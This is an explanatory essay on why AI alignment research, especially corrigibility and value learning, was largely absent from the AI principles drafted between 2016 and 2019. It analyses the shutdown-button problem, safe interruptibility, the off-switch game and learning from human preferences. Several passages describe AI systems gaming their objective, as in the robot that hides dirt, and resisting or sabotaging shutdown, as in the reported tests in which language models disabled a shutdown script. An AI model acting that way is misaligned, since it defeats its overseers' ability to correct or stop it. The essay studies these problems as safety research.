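# Why AI Alignment Researchers Had Little Part in Drafting AI Policy Before 2020

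## The first official AI principles and the researchers who worried about misaligned AI

Between 2016 and 2019, governments and expert groups wrote the first official lists of properties that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have. The main ones came from the United States, Britain, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The lists repeatedly include fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, but not a requirement that a system's own goals match what people intend. A small field of researchers had worked on that property, called AI alignment, for years, but few of them helped draft the lists.

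It is not obvious why alignment researchers had so little part. They may have had nothing drafters could use, or they may have chosen not to speak up. They may also have spoken up and been rejected by officials who saw misaligned AI as a problem for the distant future.

### A robot that hides the mess

An AI system has goal alignment when the goals it pursues match what the people it serves intend. For example, the owner of a household cleaning robot wants a clean floor, but the robot's makers train it with a score that rises as its camera picks up less dirt, because dirt on camera is easy to measure. After many attempts, the robot learns to drag a rug over the crumbs, which raises its score. The floor is still dirty, even though the robot is doing exactly what its makers told it to do and has not malfunctioned or been hacked.

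Alex Kozak of X, Google's experimental laboratory, wrote to the White House in 2016 with a version of this example, in which cleaning robots were "simply covering up messes rather than cleaning them". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, included the passage in its round-up, *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Kozak took the problem from a technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he recommended to companies that wanted safer real-world products. So people could worry about misaligned AI without believing in superintelligent machines.

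The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. The owner of a cleaning robot can lift the rug to check for hidden dirt. But alignment researchers were thinking of systems so capable that nobody would know where to look for a problem, or that would resist correction once somebody found one. They worked on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. They also worked on value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that nobody has to write the goal down in full.

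"Value alignment" is the older and broader term. It describes AI whose goals and behaviour fit human values, which raises the difficult question of whose values. When the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, explained the idea to general readers, it asked how AI could align with one person and with everyone else at the same time. The cleaning robot example doesn't raise this question because everyone agrees on how the robot should treat the rug.

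### The texts in order

- October 2016: the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its conclusion, reproduced in EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from an American privacy group, was that practitioners must keep AI governable and understandable, and its operation "consistent with human values and aspirations". The council also judged that long-term concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy".
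- January 2017: researchers and company leaders agreed the Asilomar Principles at a conference in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers had first collected the views in circulation and tried to boil them down into principles. One of the results is a clause on value alignment. No government wrote this list.
- April 2018: a committee of thirteen British peers published the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018). The peers thought the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence, and regulation specific to AI premature. They suggested five principles, which appear in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and respect data rights and privacy; citizens should have a right to education that lets them flourish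 alongside it; and nobody should give it autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".
- December 2018: an EU advisory body of 52 members released the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), with ten requirements.
- April 2019: the same group, known as the AI HLEG, published the final version, with seven.
- May 2019: 42 countries signed up to the OECD Principles, as the OECD (2019) announced on the day. There are five: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

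The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comes closest to discussing goals when it defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The cleaning robot fits that definition because people defined its score. But the definition treats the objective as something people give the machine, and it doesn't distinguish between the score and what people wanted the robot to do. The OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives" in 2023, and in 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that shows undesired behaviour.

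### The seven EU requirements

The EU list was the most detailed of the official ones, and it is the best place to look for goal alignment under another name. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the requirements are:

1. Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions, and somebody should keep watch over the system. A person may approve individual decisions ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor and step in ("on-the-loop"), or decide when and whether to use the system at all ("in-command").
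2. Technical robustness and safety. The system should withstand attack, have a fallback plan, and be accurate, reliable and reproducible.
3. Privacy and data governance, including the quality of data and control over who gets access to it.
4. Transparency. People should be able to trace and understand decisions, and should know when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities.
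6. Societal and environmental well-being, with future generations and other living beings in view.
7. Accountability, through audits and a route to redress.

The list of requirements changed substantially after the December draft. The experts merged eight of the ten draft requirements into four (robustness with safety, for example), kept accountability and transparency, and added societal and environmental well-being. Some of that last requirement may have come from "beneficence", a principle they dropped, but its addition shows that a new heading could still enter the list at that stage.

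Technical robustness comes closest to goal alignment. In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence explained safety as making sure that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do", while minimising unintended consequences. Taken alone, this explanation could generously be read as including goal alignment.

The word "supposed" is ambiguous. If it refers to what the owner wants, the robot fails the test by hiding crumbs under the rug. But it could also refer to the specification the makers wrote, and then the robot passes, because it is accurate by its own score, it hides the crumbs reliably, and an independent laboratory could reproduce the result. The draft's examples suggest the second reading. Under robustness, the experts discussed errors, corrupted data, hackers and unexpected situations, all of which can keep a system from fulfilling its purpose, but they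 did not discuss a system that works perfectly and has the wrong purpose.

Human oversight helps more, because it does not assume that the specification is right. The draft called for more testing and stricter governance as autonomy increases, and for users to be free not to follow a system's recommendation. It also recommended a fail-safe shutdown in a passage on design methods. These are sensible protections against a misaligned system, but oversight only gives a person the chance to catch a bad goal, and someone still has to think to look for hidden problems.

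In the draft's passage on oversight, the experts wrote that AI systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Two years earlier, in a submission to the White House that MIRI excerpted, Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had described the research problem of ensuring that learning algorithms "behave as intended when the feedback signal becomes sparse or disappears". The match is close enough that somebody probably carried the phrase over, though it is not clear who. If so, a piece of alignment research did reach the EU draft, as a single unexplained sentence. The draft mentions the loss of "value alignment" by name only in a footnote on self-improving general AI, in a sub-section on which the group could not agree.

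### Who the researchers were

Technical alignment researchers try to work out how to build systems with the right goals, or at least systems that people can correct. Governance researchers study what states and companies should do about AI. The two groups shared funders, conferences and sometimes corridors, and it is easy to run them together. The technical work went on mainly in these places:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the mathematics of how very capable AI would reason and how people might keep it under control.
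- The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, concentrated on value learning. Russell also took the case to ethicists, with a contribution called "Towards Provably Beneficial AI" in The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*.
- OpenAI, which began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, had safety researchers working alongside people building more capable systems.
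- DeepMind's safety team sat inside Google's London laboratory and worked with Oxford on, among other things, systems that do not resist interruption.

Three other organisations either mixed the two kinds of work or left the technical part mostly to others:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, housed technical researchers and a governance group.
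- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge leaned toward policy. Its co-founders were Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and all three spoke at Asilomar, according to CSER (2017).
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised conferences, campaigned and gave grants, including the money for the Hastings Center report.

MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI are the core AI-risk organisations, meaning groups founded or funded partly out of concern about catastrophe from advanced AI. They had some part in the drafting. Tallinn was one of the 52 EU experts, and Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin of CSER contributed advice. But Tallinn was there as an entrepreneur and funder, and Belfield and Avin worked on governance, so an AI-risk organisation could be represented without any technical alignment researcher taking part.

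### How an outsider could change the text

In a typical consultation, officials or appointed experts write a draft, publish it, invite comments until a deadline, and then revise. The EU process followed this pattern, as described in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Nathalie Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group. The draft came out on 18 December 2018, and anyone could comment through an online form for six weeks. More than 500 commenters responded. The experts had until their last meeting, on 18 and 19 March 2019, to consider the comments, and they published a summary of how they had dealt with them alongside the final text.

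The group did change its draft in response to comments. Several people asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Many complained that the draft muddled ethics with law, so the group set up a small legal task force and separated "lawful" from "ethical" in its definition of trustworthy AI. In both cases the commenters agreed and the remedy was fairly plain. On general AI the commenters disagreed with each other, and so did the experts, whose rules told them to adopt documents by consensus if they could. A proposal that divided the experts was therefore at a disadvantage, even if it was good.

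Outsiders had different ways to contribute elsewhere. The White House held workshops and issued a request for information before it published its report, so respondents had no draft wording to amend. The Lords committee issued a call for evidence, heard witnesses and visited DeepMind and Cambridge. At the OECD, more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and passed their work to a committee, which consulted other OECD bodies. To influence that work, an outsider had to join the expert group or know a member. Smuha notes that several of the EU experts also served on the OECD group, which borrowed the term "Trustworthy AI". Wording accepted in Brussels therefore had a good chance of being adopted by other bodies.

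### Four questions about readiness, and two about blame

The EU experts had a further problem, because the Commission wanted more than another list of principles. Smuha describes the task as making principles concrete by spelling out what a developer should do to ensure human autonomy, or what a company should do to ensure transparency. Regulatory readiness measures how far a concept has moved toward being that concrete. It depends on whether the concept is defined, whether someone can measure it on a real system, whether there is a pass mark, and whether someone other than the system's maker can check the result.

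The drink-driving limit in England and Wales meets all the criteria. The law defines the offence by the concentration of alcohol in the body, an instrument measures it, the limit for blood is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres, and the police can check whether drivers comply. In 2018, goal alignment could be defined in a sentence, as above, but nobody had an instrument that could measure a trained system's goals. Without a measurement, there was little basis for setting a pass mark or carrying out inspections.

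That does not settle the matter, because the lists were not laws, and a concept too vague for a law can still be good enough for a principle. The EU guidelines were voluntary, and Smuha herself calls the OECD principles relatively abstract.

There are two possible explanations for why goal alignment stayed out of the principles. The supply-side explanation is that alignment researchers had nothing drafters could use, or chose not to offer it. The test is whether drafters would have included better text if researchers had offered it. The drafters'-choice explanation is that drafters received text on goal alignment and declined it, or would have declined it. Testing this requires checking whether usable text existed for drafters who were willing to include it.

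If the drafters would have accepted better text but none existed, the responsibility lies mostly with the researchers. If usable text existed and the drafters passed over it, the responsibility lies with the drafters. If the researchers had no text and the drafters would have refused it anyway, neither side could have changed the outcome alone, and a researcher who stayed out of the drafting in 2018 would not have changed these documents by joining it.

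## The case that corrigibility was not ready to be written into rules

Corrigibility looks like the easiest of the alignment researchers' ideas to turn into a rule, because legislators who disagree about human values can still agree that a machine should stop when its operator tells it to. Researchers had been writing about the problem since at least 2010, so a drafter in 2018 could reasonably have expected to find a requirement ready to copy.

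Before 2020, alignment researchers had no corrigibility rule ready for drafters to use. A group led by MIRI tried to specify a well-behaved shutdown button and reported that it had failed. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley proved some positive results, but only under conditions that no inspector could have confirmed on a working product. It is hard to blame drafters for leaving out the field's more difficult ideas when it could not supply a rule about an off switch.

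### Five conditions for a shutdown button

A machine that picks whichever action best serves its goal can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because it will rate being off, when it can achieve nothing, as a bad outcome. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI would target the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

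Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong among them, turned the detonator into a button. They looked for a utility function, meaning the numerical score that an agent tries to maximise, that would meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
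4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it gets on with its normal task.

The obvious approach is to award the agent points for shutting down on command. If the award is too small, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm to provoke its programmers into pressing it. The award has to match what the agent would have earned by carrying on, and that amount changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore used a version of Armstrong's method that adjusts the award automatically:

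- If nobody presses the button: U = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂)
- If somebody presses it: U = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁)
- The adjustment: f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

U is the agent's total score. The agent takes a first action, a₁, then observes o, which includes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action, a₂. Uₙ is the score for the normal task and Uₛ is the score for shutting down properly. E[…] is the average score the agent expects, given its first action and whether anyone has pressed the button.

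Suppose the cleaning robot expects 100 points from a day's cleaning and 5 from shutting down. The adjustment is 95 points, so the robot expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it has no reason to guard the button or press it. Once somebody presses it, the robot can't change the 95, because the adjustment depends only on the first action. The robot can still earn the other 5 by shutting down, so it does.

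Soares and colleagues then showed how the method fails. In their example, an agent is writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra effort. Suppose skipping this work raises the agent's expected task score from 100 to 101 but cuts its shutdown score from 5 to −1,000, because the machines will not stop. The adjustment grows to 1,101 to compensate, so the agent expects 101 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore skips the work, however dangerous the machines are, which breaks the fourth condition.

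The formula also leads the agent to act as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it earns 5 points on average. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the formula assigns building the arm a value of 10 points. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues warned that in a more serious setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they went badly.

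"Corrigibility" also rejected a simpler remedy, penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. An agent that stood to gain from deception would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed. A regulator who prohibited a list of manipulative acts would face the same problem.

Even "shut down" is hard to define for a system in the middle of a job. If the agent on the building site stops every crane at once, it may endanger the people below, but if it first dismantles what it has built, part of it must keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution to the shutdown problem "does not yet exist". A drafter who read their paper would have found a good list of desired properties and a proof that the best available method did not satisfy all of them.

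### Interruptions that leave no trace

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, made more progress on a narrower question. When the paper came out in June 2016, MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented it as a new angle on corrigibility. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the opening example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. These interruptions give the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors, and it might equally learn to disable the shutdown button.

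Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns, so that in the long run it behaves as well as if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property and that Sarsa, a similar one, does not.

Both algorithms estimate how much each action is worth in each situation, and after every step they move the estimate toward a target:

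- Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best action in the new situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next)

The reward just received is r, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a person interrupts the agent and forces it to take an action, Sarsa uses the value of that action, so the interruption lowers its estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action, even if the agent was forced to take a different one.

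In one of the proofs, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move and earn 1 at every step in a place where a person may interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. But if a person interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa takes the interruptions into account and learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still values the move at 2. Orseau and Armstrong made a small change to Sarsa to fix this, so that it learns from the action it would have chosen instead of the one a person forced on it.

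"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in any computable environment without randomness. This answered people who thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine must resist shutdown.

It was much less useful as the basis for a rule. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function, and the cleaning robot went wrong because its designers hadn't. If that robot were safely interruptible, its owner could stop it every time it dragged the rug over the crumbs, but it would later do the same thing again, because the theorem guarantees that interruptions don't change what it learns.

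The proof also requires the button to fail some of the time. An agent that always stopped on command might never explore enough to learn its task, so the proof has the agent obey each press only with a certain probability, which rises toward 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule allows the chance that a press does nothing after t steps to be as high as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A designer can choose a lower failure rate, but few safety inspectors would accept any planned failure rate in an emergency stop.

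The result for Q-learning also assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether all learning algorithms could be made safe in this way. Their example was methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action.

### A robot that asks first

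The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown: making it indifferent to shutdown, making it ignore the possibility, as Q-learning does, or making it uncertain about its own goal. The Berkeley group worked on the third approach as part of its research on value learning. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but does not know how much the human values the action.

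Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot instead waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacked.

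Real people make mistakes. If the human misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability e, waiting yields 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e. This reaches zero when e is 3/7, about 43%. Above that, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is a fairly harmless failure.

A robot is a bigger problem when it is more confident that the action is good. In the table, only that confidence changes, and the payoffs stay the same.

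| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting at once yields | Waiting for a faultless human yields | Waiting stops paying when the human errs more than | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time | Acts without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never | Acts without asking |

A robot that is certain of the +10 gains nothing by waiting for a faultless human, and it loses by waiting for anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

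A regulator who required machines to be uncertain about their goals would have to decide how uncertain they should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, past a certain point, a more uncertain robot defers more and does less good, and that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The right amount of uncertainty depends on the task and on how reliable the person at the off switch is. The researchers also warned that a robot with another way of learning what the human wants might disable the switch, learn what the human wants, and only then decide whether to act.

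Others soon questioned the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) described the original's patterns of beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, so it worked out the robot's choice for any such pattern.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raised a more damaging objection. The robot in the off-switch game is unsure what the human wants, but its programmers have described the possibilities correctly. In Carey's example, they sometimes make a mistake. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it scores the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both scores are higher than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, and then ignores the order to shut down for the same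 reason.

The loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in any other case, so no way of giving orders makes the system worth using. The system is uncertain about what the human wants, as the theory recommends, but that doesn't help when what the human actually wants is not among the possibilities it considers.

Carey found that a hard-coded shutdown command solves this version of the problem. The human orders the safe action, shuts the system down if it disobeys, and gains 0.9 on average. But the faulty system avoids the point where the command works if it can find a route around it. Carey therefore asked for a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, attached to a system with no incentive to remove or bypass it. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not have one.

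### What an inspector could have checked

Of the four questions about regulatory readiness, corrigibility does best on the first, whether it had been defined. Soares and colleagues had defined it in words, and Orseau and Armstrong had formally defined a narrower property. But the definitions did not agree, since a safely interruptible robot can keep returning to the behaviour its owner is trying to correct. Researchers were still working on the definition long after the EU experts had finished. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still listed corrigibility as a direction for research. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt gave a stricter definition, called shutdown instructability. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises one of its conditions as requiring that somebody issue a shutdown command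 whenever carrying on would do more harm than good on average, which an inspector could hardly confirm for a product in use.

Measurement was a bigger obstacle. The theorems apply to agents whose utility function or table of values someone has written down. A neural network in 2019 had millions of learned numbers, and nobody could identify which ones determined how it would respond to an off switch. Researchers could instead observe how a system behaved. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built tiny simulated worlds, including one in which an agent could press a button to disable its own interruption. This was probably the closest the field had to a test, but an inspector could have learned very little about a commercial product from an agent's behaviour on a small grid.

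Nobody could propose a pass mark either. Soares and colleagues did not know how much effort an agent should spend on preserving its own shutdown behaviour. They ruled out "at all costs", because such an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. An independent check would have required access to the maker's reward function and assurance that it contained no mistakes, but the shutdown button is there to guard against such mistakes. An outsider could perhaps have verified Carey's small module, but Carey argued that even a working module gives no protection if the rest of the system can avoid it.

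So the case holds for any rule that depends on inspection. In 2019 no regulator could have certified a system as corrigible.

### A duty that needs no theorem

The reply is that drafters can require an off switch without a theorem. EU law already required emergency stops on most industrial machines, and an inspector can test one by pressing it. The EU experts asked for the same thing in AI. Their guidelines of April 2019 came with a trial checklist that asked developers whether they had ensured "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation where needed". It also asked whether the procedure ended the process entirely, ended part of it, or handed control to a person. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, and the experts kept the stop-button question in the final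 list of July 2020. The list is a self-assessment tool, so it does not require developers to include a stop button.

Later texts go further. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct to guide the development of its own AI models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* calls for an off switch for powerful systems and, in a separate clause, opposes any design that would let a system resist shutdown.

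The EU question is about equipment, and a developer can answer it by pointing to a button. Microsoft's rule and the declaration's separate clause are about whether the system will let people use the button, which is corrigibility. A drafter in 2019 could have written that rule in one sentence, without any mathematics. The official lists already included many principles that nobody could yet measure, so the immaturity of the research explains the lack of a test for corrigibility much better than it explains the lack of any mention of it.

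A rule requiring an off switch would still have missed most of what worried alignment researchers. A cleaning robot may have a working off switch, but its owner will not use it while the floor looks clean. An operator can stop an agent on a building site and find that the cranes it programmed are still moving. An off switch also does not help if the system manipulates people into not using it.

By 2025 researchers could test some of this on real products. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave language models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they reported that several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when they were told not to interfere. In some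 versions of the test, the sabotage rate reached 97%.

Researchers disagree about what this shows about the models' goals. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about whether to finish the tasks or allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the rate of resistance depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. So a regulator can now measure resistance to shutdown, but would still have to decide which wording to use and how much resistance is too much. The EU experts could not have used a test like this in 2019, because the products they had in mind, such as systems for credit scoring or medical diagnosis, could not find a shutdown script, let alone rewrite it.

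## The case that value learning was not ready to be written into rules

Value learning was meant to give a machine the right goal, while an off switch is a remedy for a machine that already has the wrong one. The cleaning robot would learn from its owner that the goal is a clean floor rather than a clean camera image, so nobody would have to write a score that the robot could raise without cleaning the floor.

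By 2019 researchers had an exact definition of the problem and one method that worked in simulators, but nothing a regulator could test on a product. Russell, one of the field's leaders, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that there were no recommendations for keeping control of AI that a government could implement. He said a rule that "AI systems must be safe and controllable" would have no effect, because the terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known way to ensure safety or controllability.

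### Learning a goal by watching

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell defined in 2000, the machine starts from measurements of someone's behaviour over time and works out what reward function that person is optimising. This is appealing because people often act on their goals more reliably than they describe them.

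*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning, one easy to fix and one hard. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn the goal of getting that person coffee, rather than getting coffee for itself, and a designer can build that in. The harder problem is that people doing a task efficiently are poor teachers. Someone making a quick cup of coffee doesn't stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

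Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modeled the problem as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The off-switch game applies the same idea to a single decision.

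In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48, but the robot starts out treating every strength of preference as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that the human prefers paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. A human who wants to teach the robot makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less. A robot that expects to be taught concludes that the human values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

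A robot that cooperates with a person learns better than one that only watches, but it would have been harder to inspect, because whether it learns the right goal depends on the person as well as the machine. The same robot might serve a patient teacher well and a hurried one badly, and laboratory tests of the robot alone would not show the difference.

### Cake or salad

People also make mistakes, and a machine that learns from their behaviour has to determine which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens when the machine isn't given that information. They modelled a person as a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, biases included, and assumed that the machine could observe only the actions.

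Suppose somebody picks cake over salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Worth of cake | Worth of salad | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth most |
| A perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth least |
| Someone with no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes cake from fixed habit |

Someone who eats cake may want it, may want to avoid it but choose badly, or may have no preference. A helpful machine should bring cake in the first case, keep it away in the second, and need not do either in the third. Watching more meals does not help the machine tell these cases apart, because each explanation can be extended to fit every later choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the machine knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, and proved that any reward function still fits, given a suitable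 planner (a way of turning goals into choices). The machine also has no safe fallback, because whatever it does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some goal that fits the evidence.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the cake-hater, even though that explanation looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A programmer can turn the cake-lover into the cake-hater by putting one minus sign in front of the values and another in front of the rule for choosing. That adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

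The habit explanation does even better on this measure. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the habit explanation contains little else. The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also state where the person goes wrong and by how much. It would have to include, for instance, that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods in one experiment, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the true explanation is longer but did not prove it. If they were right, a machine that favours short explanations will tend to conclude that people want nothing.

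Yet people work out what their friends want every day. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. Designers would have to supply them. Value learning would still be possible, and the two researchers hoped that a few minimal assumptions would be enough. But anyone writing an official standard for it would have had to decide, for example, whether a machine should treat a gambler's nightly return to a betting site as a preference or a failing.

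### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

The nearest thing to a working method came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Three processes ran side by side:

1. An agent acted in a simulator and learned to earn as much predicted reward as it could.
2. Software picked pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which was better.
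3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusted its predictions to fit the person's answers.

The predictor turns rewards into probabilities with a formula much like the one behind chess ratings:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula gives about a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The formula and the 10% allowance are both normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because they treat people as mostly right and more likely to make mistakes when the two clips have similar rewards.

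The method needed surprisingly little feedback:

- With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to ordinary training on the true score across a set of eight simulated robotics tasks.
- With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents made good progress on most of seven Atari games. On Qbert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright.
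- With 800, another learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300 a driving agent learned to keep level with other cars.

The backflip mattered most because it was unclear how anyone could have written a score for it. But the lack of a score also made success hard to measure. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues could measure how well the method had worked because the games keep a score, which they had hidden from the agent. They could judge the backflip only by watching the video. A regulator inspecting a real product would nearly always lack a score too.

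Feedback also went out of date, so people had to keep judging as the agent changed. When they gave all their judgements at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. In September 2019, five months after the EU guidelines were published, the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* still described even the choice of which clips to show people as an open research problem.

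### What the gridworlds measured

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, illustrates eight safety problems in simulated worlds no larger than ten squares by ten, including the one with the interruption button. Each world has a visible reward, from which the agent learns, and a hidden "performance function" that records what the designers wanted. In half of the problems, the reward and the performance function differ, which gives a small example of a misaligned goal.

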